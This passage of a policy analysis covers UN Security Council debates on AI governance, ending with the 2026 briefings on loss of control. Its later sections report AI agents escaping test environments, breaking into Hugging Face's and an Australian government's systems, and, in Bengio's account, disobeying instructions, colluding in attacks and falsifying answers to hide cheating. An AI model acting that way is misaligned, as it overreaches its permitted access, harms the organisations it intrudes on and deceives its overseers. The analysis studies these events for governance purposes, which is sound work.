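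Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, said the subject was "quite visceral" for Africans because naval technology had carried Africans into slavery and gunpowder had killed them in large numbers. He wanted a global framework to limit the power that a few countries and companies hold over everyone else. President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud of Somalia warned of "digital colonialism", in which outsiders control the technology and data of the communities most affected.

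Other members had made more specific requests in 2024. Sierra Leone and Guyana supported a global fund for AI, which Guterres's advisory body had recommended. Mozambique asked for technology transfer and for binding standards on AI in armed conflict. Ecuador's foreign minister raised the idea of an international regulator for the physical products that make up AI, and hoped that geopolitical conflict would not prevent it.

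In return, the United States offered its export packages, China promised 200 training and assistance programmes, and Russia announced technical assistance and a network of AI associations from the BRICS group of emerging economies. Each offer would tie the recipient more closely to the country that made it, which is the dependence that several African speakers feared.

The Council can supply very little of this, because it has no development fund and cannot give poorer countries computing power. African members still did not join Russia in wanting the Council to stay out of AI. Mozambique saw a "crucial role" for it in leading efforts on AI, and Sierra Leone saw a "critical role" in ensuring responsible use. Many of the conflicts and peace operations on the Council's agenda are in Africa, which gave these members a practical reason to want it involved. For the same reason, Attaf's warning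 that Africa refuses to become a "lab rat" for military and security technology applies to UN missions as well as to foreign armies.

### Proposals for the Council

Slovenia's president asked in 2025 for regular briefings by the Secretary-General on AI developments that affect peace and security. With a fixed schedule, the Council would discuss AI regardless of which country held the presidency, but such a schedule would be hard to obtain. Switzerland and others had sought analytical reports from the Secretary-General to follow up on the 2024 statement on science, but failed, according to Security Council Report.

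Several members wanted the Council to use AI in its own work. Denmark described how AI might help monitor a ceasefire. Software would process data from satellites, drones and sensors as it arrived, track troops, vehicles and artillery, and alert UN staff, who now rely on manual reports. Guyana proposed similar tools to detect sanctions evasion. It also wanted the Council to write ethical requirements for AI into peacekeeping mandates and to train peacekeepers to recognise AI-driven threats. Such requirements could help prevent errors such as mistaking farm vehicles for artillery. If the UN repeated such an error, one side might accuse the other of breaking the ceasefire.

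Poland and Morocco went furthest in supporting a rule-making role for the Council. President Karol Nawrocki of Poland said that the Council could lead in developing rules for AI in armed conflict and enforce limits on its use against people. Morocco suggested an approach like that of resolution 1540 for cases in which AI capabilities might reach terrorists. In that 2004 resolution, the Council required every state to pass and enforce laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups.

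Applying the same approach to AI would be difficult because nuclear material is scarce and governments can guard it, whereas anyone can copy software. Yann LeCun of Meta told the Council in 2024 that users had downloaded his company's free Llama models 650 million times in about a year and a half. A Council resolution would have to specify which capabilities states must control, and would revive Egypt's complaint about the Council legislating for other states.

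### After the Korean debate

On 31 December 2025, the last day of its two-year term, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI with France, Denmark and Greece. The four governments recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace and pledged to "remain seized of the implications of AI to this mandate". They said that uses of AI must comply with international law, and urged members and others to "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks". In a commentary, the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, points out that they took no position on AI governance and welcomes this as a way to keep watching the risks without a dispute over jurisdiction.

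The wording avoided a dispute, but it also shows how little support there was. Four of the Council's fifteen members signed the text, which is not binding. All four are European, which will not have reassured those who share Russia's view of the Council's membership.

In its March 2026 study, Security Council Report concluded that members should deal with technology more systematically, in coordination with other UN bodies and before the dangers are fully visible. It considered how to handle technology consistently across existing agenda items more important than whether technology belongs on the agenda. Its recommendations included an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which members could join without settling the argument over the Council's mandate.

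On 2 September 2026 the Council held an informal interactive dialogue, a closed format, on practical applications of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. The choice of subject fits a finding in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, the paper subtitled *Aware but Unwired*. Its researchers expect permanent members that are developing military AI to resist regulation of it, and consider the use of AI in the Council's own work a less contested place to begin. They identify five gaps:

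- The Council has no regular access to technical expertise on the risks of AI.
- It does not consistently consider AI when it deals with particular countries.
- Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm that involves AI.
- It has not worked out when AI contributes to a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the Charter.
- It lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for prevention, mediation, peace operations and sanctions monitoring.

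An informal expert group could help with the first two. The third is harder, because an attacker can hide behind software and governments may withhold the evidence that would identify the attacker.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation also argues that the debates may help to create law. Customary international law arises from what states do and their belief that the law requires it. Governments may gradually build up both by repeating a phrase such as "meaningful human control" in the Council, in Assembly resolutions and in UN reports. This is plausible over a long period, but only if states mean roughly the same thing by the phrase. Their conduct also counts, and armies that deploy increasingly autonomous weapons are creating practice that weighs against a rule requiring human control.

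### When AI counts as a threat to the peace

Article 39 of the UN Charter lets the Council decide what counts as a threat to the peace, and the Charter sets no test. Security Council Report describes the decision as political rather than strictly legal, and shows that members have interpreted the term broadly. In 2014 they determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. In 2020 they described the COVID-19 pandemic as "likely to endanger" peace, a milder phrase from the Charter's rules on settling disputes. Nothing in the Charter's text prevents members from deciding that a harmful use of AI is also a threat to the peace.

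Under Article 34 of the Charter, the Council can also take the less drastic step of investigating any situation that might lead to international friction, without first finding a threat to the peace. Members could use this power after an AI-assisted attack whose origin was disputed.

Cyberattacks are the closest precedent, and governments have been cautious about them. Many have written to the Council about attacks on their networks, but few have cited Article 39. After Georgia reported a large cyberattack on its government offices, courts and media, Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States raised it in March 2020 in a closed discussion under "any other business", which produced no formal outcome. The Council met formally in September 2024, at Lebanon's request, after communication devices exploded across the country, killing and injuring civilians. In both cases members discussed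 an attack on a particular country rather than the technology in general.

A first case involving AI would probably take the same form, with the Council calling a particular attack or conflict a threat to the peace rather than AI itself. That would also avoid Russia's objection to the general subject. The Council would find it hardest to make such a finding if a permanent member had used the system, because that member could veto it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Article 39.

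## Whether advanced AI is itself a threat to peace

Most of the dangers that speakers describe to the Council come from people using AI, such as an army that bombs the wrong building on a program's advice or a terrorist who asks a chatbot how to make a poison. In these cases the AI system does roughly what its user wants, and the Council can in principle condemn or sanction someone. In a loss of control, a system does something its developers and users did not want, and they cannot correct or stop it. There may be no hostile government or criminal involved, only a company whose product behaved unexpectedly.

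Misuse and loss of control can overlap. A criminal might release an agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) that then attacks targets the criminal never chose. The two dangers still call for different remedies. Rules against misuse limit who may use a system and for what, while rules against loss of control limit what companies may build. In December 2024 an expert told the Council there was no evidence that existing systems threatened humanity's survival. Less than two years later, France called a meeting about systems that might escape human control.

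### LeCun's reassurance

That expert was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, whose briefing is in the United Nations transcript of the American meeting. He said the systems of the day could not really reason or plan. If so, they could hardly pursue a goal against people who were trying to stop them. For more capable future systems, he relied on guardrails, the limits that developers build in. He also thought open-source models, which anyone can download and change, were the safer course. Meta had an interest in that conclusion, since it gave away its own Llama models.

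LeCun's claim about ability no longer holds. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models, taking about 17,600 actions over five days. Whether or not such agents "really" plan, they could keep working towards a goal for days, which was all that mattered to the company under attack.

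His claim about guardrails is harder to judge because he was speaking of later systems. A test environment is one kind of guardrail, and it failed here. Anthropic has also reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests, so the problem is not confined to one company. Developers may learn to build better barriers, as LeCun could reply, but they were already releasing more capable agents before they had done so.

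Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, who briefed the same meeting, was more concerned with who could study machines than with whether they would escape control. She argued for public investment in research so that companies would not be the only ones with knowledge of the most capable systems.

### Bengio's warning

Yoshua Bengio argued the opposite at the Korean debate in September 2025. He and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Bengio warned that power could become concentrated in the hands of whoever controls the best systems, that people could use AI maliciously, and that humans could lose control of it. He called for international agreements that states can verify.

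Verification matters because governments are competing, and a state that expects its rival to cheat has little reason to restrain its own companies. Checking would also be difficult because inspectors cannot tell from outside a data centre what a model inside it can do, whereas they can count missiles. Bengio's remedy therefore depends on technical methods as well as political will.

Yejin Choi, the other scientist at that debate, wanted governments to invest in smaller, more adaptable systems that more people could afford to build, and pointed out that leading models work less well in many languages other than English (Mishra, 2025, *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council*). Her proposal would reduce the concentration of power that worried Bengio. But if the smaller systems became capable enough to be dangerous, it could also make loss of control harder to prevent,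 because governments would have many more developers to watch.

Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, dismissed existential risk, along with social equity and climate change, as an ideological preoccupation that stands in the way of progress. He did not answer Bengio's technical points.

### Why France called the 2026 meeting

A year later, people who feared loss of control could cite incidents as well as forecasts. The UN's Scientific Panel described the Hugging Face incident in a brief published as the General Assembly opened. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The Center on International Cooperation lists both events in the background to the meeting, along with growing calls to slow the development of the most capable systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI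 and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were among those who had asked for a slower pace, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026).

Governments were also paying far more attention to AI. In the General Assembly's annual debate, 128 of 194 statements mentioned it, up from five statements four years earlier. Guterres had just named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

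France justified the Council's involvement by arguing that AI gives more people access to dual-use expertise, knowledge that can serve peaceful or harmful ends, in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The Council already works to keep weapons in these fields from spreading, so the argument puts AI within its existing mandate without any new theory. But the argument covers only misuse, and gives no reason for the Council to deal with a system that causes harm nobody intended.

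The Australian case helps fill that gap. An American company's agent entered an Australian government system, apparently without anyone ordering an attack. Australia would have treated the same intrusion by a foreign intelligence service as a hostile act. An agent that disabled a power grid or interfered with a missile-warning system could start a crisis before either government knew that no one had ordered the action. The Charter does not require a threat to the peace to have a culprit, as the Council's decision on Ebola showed. But reading a database falls far short of such a threat, and neither incident comes close to proving that AI in general threatens peace.

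Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared AI with HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and with the atom at the start of the nuclear age. He said the world must regulate AI, as it had nuclear technology, to gain the benefits and avoid the worst, Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. He also said AI's capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks, and urged states to make common rules within the UN, 尚 and 谭 reported.

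### What the four briefers said

Bengio began with recent incidents in which, he said, AI agents had disobeyed their instructions, worked together to attack other computer systems and falsified answers to hide their cheating. "They took actions that would be crimes if committed ..." he told members, according to the text of his speech, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He said companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solution.

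He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings of being a marketing stunt, and replied that independent experts had validated the evidence. That is a good answer about the incidents, which establish that agents can defy instructions and get past barriers. But the claim that people will be unable to stop more capable agents is still a prediction, and the incidents do not establish it.

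Companies had said they would slow down if they could, but Bengio also rejected their claim that competition leaves them no choice. "The race is not a law of nature," he said. He is right that each company chooses its own pace, but one that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to the others. His proposals deal with this by applying to everyone. He wanted licences for frontier AI, a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote systems that are safe by design.

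Altman told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He said companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it (make it pursue the goals people intend), monitor it and keep it safe. Coming two months after OpenAI's own agents had escaped a test, this was a demanding standard, and he left open who would decide whether a company had met it. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes his proposals:

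- common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how risky they are
- fast and accurate reporting and classification of incidents
- secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts can warn each other of new weaknesses

He also said that accountable governments must shape decisions of this importance, rather than leaving them to "labs in San Francisco alone".

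Amodei described AI as a possible "risk to humanity as a whole" if people manage it badly. He named two main dangers: misuse, especially to develop biological weapons, and capabilities that grow faster than developers can control. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States would also need ways to assess frontier models and verify that others are keeping their commitments. He proposed common global tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying governments of incidents that matter to global security.

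Clément Delangue spoke for Hugging Face, the company that had been attacked. He wanted developers to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, so that others could learn from an attack. This would help more defenders than Amodei's notifications, which would mainly inform governments. But a complete trace could also teach attackers a working method or expose a victim's data.

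Delangue considered the unequal distribution of powerful AI the greatest danger, whether between attackers and defenders, between a few companies and everyone else, or between a few countries and the rest of the world. He favoured open-source tools as a way to spread control. The meeting's chairman had just invoked HAL 9000, and Delangue warned that science-fiction imagery and talk of AI as if it were human could frighten the public and distort decisions.

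His own experience supported part of this. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model in its defence because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Safeguards intended to hinder attackers had made defence harder. But attackers can use a less restricted model too, and once people have downloaded an open model, its developer cannot take it back.

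All three companies had something to gain from the rules they proposed. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford safety tests more easily than a new competitor can, and common standards would stop rivals from saving money by skipping the tests. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open models. The proposals may still be right, and some would hurt the companies that made them. Mandatory reporting, for example, would expose OpenAI's failures. But the companies' interests give governments good reason to take advice from outsiders before settling the thresholds and exemptions.

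### How the permanent members replied

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, accepted the warnings almost entirely. He told the Council that the companies were saying governments could not leave disaster prevention to them, and that "they are right". He called for safe systems, openness from companies and better protection against accidents. He said Britain would put the control of AI at the centre of its 2027 G20 presidency and seek a single set of global standards.

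The United States drew the opposite conclusion. Kratsios said that worries about control over AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global structures to constrain it, and warned that international discussion of AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In 2025 he had dismissed existential risk as a concern, while in 2026 he objected more to the proposed remedy. He again offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts President Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of China's president, Xi Jinping.

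China's ambassador, Fu Cong, recognised risks within AI systems as well as risks from their use. He asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and said that humans must always make the final decision in military uses. Much of his speech was about access to AI. He said that every country should be free to choose its AI products, and that exclusive groups of states would produce incompatible systems and standards, which he called a hidden danger to global security. He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, created on China's initiative, which he described as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. Xinhua does not report that he asked the Council itself to regulate frontier models, so China's support for governance through the UN is compatible with a very small role for the Council.

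Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Lepkin, wanted any dialogue to be inclusive, based on consensus and conducted between governments. The last condition would allow company executives to take part only as guests, if at all. It has some merit because executives are not elected, but governments cannot assess frontier models without information that only the companies hold.

### Which proposals need the Council

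Governments can agree to report AI incidents to each other without involving the Council. Before Xi's visit to Washington that week, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. By 8 October the Center on International Cooperation was describing a narrow deal between them on the subject. This covers the two countries with the leading developers but leaves out other states that may be victims, such as Australia. A wider system would need the common definition that Bengio proposed, which technical bodies could draft. The Council's role would follow a serious incident, when it could use its existing power to investigate if states disputed what happened.

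Common evaluation standards need the Security Council even less. Specialists have to design tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or will evade oversight, and revise them as models improve. National AI institutes or a standards body could do that, with political support from the G20. The United States is also a G20 member, so Britain will still meet American resistance there.

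A licensing system would begin with national laws requiring companies to obtain permission before they train or release a powerful model. Such laws in the United States and China could cover most of the leading developers. International agreement would help stop companies from moving to countries with weaker rules. The Council could in theory require every state to license powerful models, but the United States could veto the resolution, so acting through the Council would still require American cooperation.

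The ban on using AI for biological weapons is the most closely connected to the Council. Much of it already exists. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any method, and Council resolution 1540 covers non-state groups. Article VI of the convention lets a party take a suspected breach to the Council, but the convention has no inspectorate to verify compliance. The convention's parties could agree on an explicit AI ban, and the Council could tell all governments how their duties under resolution 1540 apply to AI models. Any permanent member could still block an investigation of itself or an ally.

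Most of what the briefers wanted is therefore a matter for other forums or national governments. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the company leaders' warnings require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Such efforts can proceed without a Council resolution, but they can achieve little without the governments that host the companies.

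### Frontier AI at the November debate

Guterres took up several of the briefers' ideas in his address to the Council on 24 November. He called for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and matching safeguards. Xinhua reports that he also wanted a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He looked to two bodies outside the Council, the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, to do the main work of building this cooperation.

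Guterres went further than the company heads on accountability. He said people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because the world acted to hold their makers to account, and that AI companies should meet the same standard. Regulators in those industries can ground an aircraft, withdraw a drug or shut down a reactor, but Guterres did not say who should have the equivalent power over an AI model.

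At the same debate, Fu repeated that AI must always remain under human control and that states must deal with the risks that arise within AI itself. According to Xinhua, he added that technology has greatly shortened the time between receiving information and acting on it, and he asked governments to stay calm and leave enough time for diplomacy. That advice would be especially useful after an attack by an AI agent, because the government attacked might need days to find out whether anyone had ordered it.
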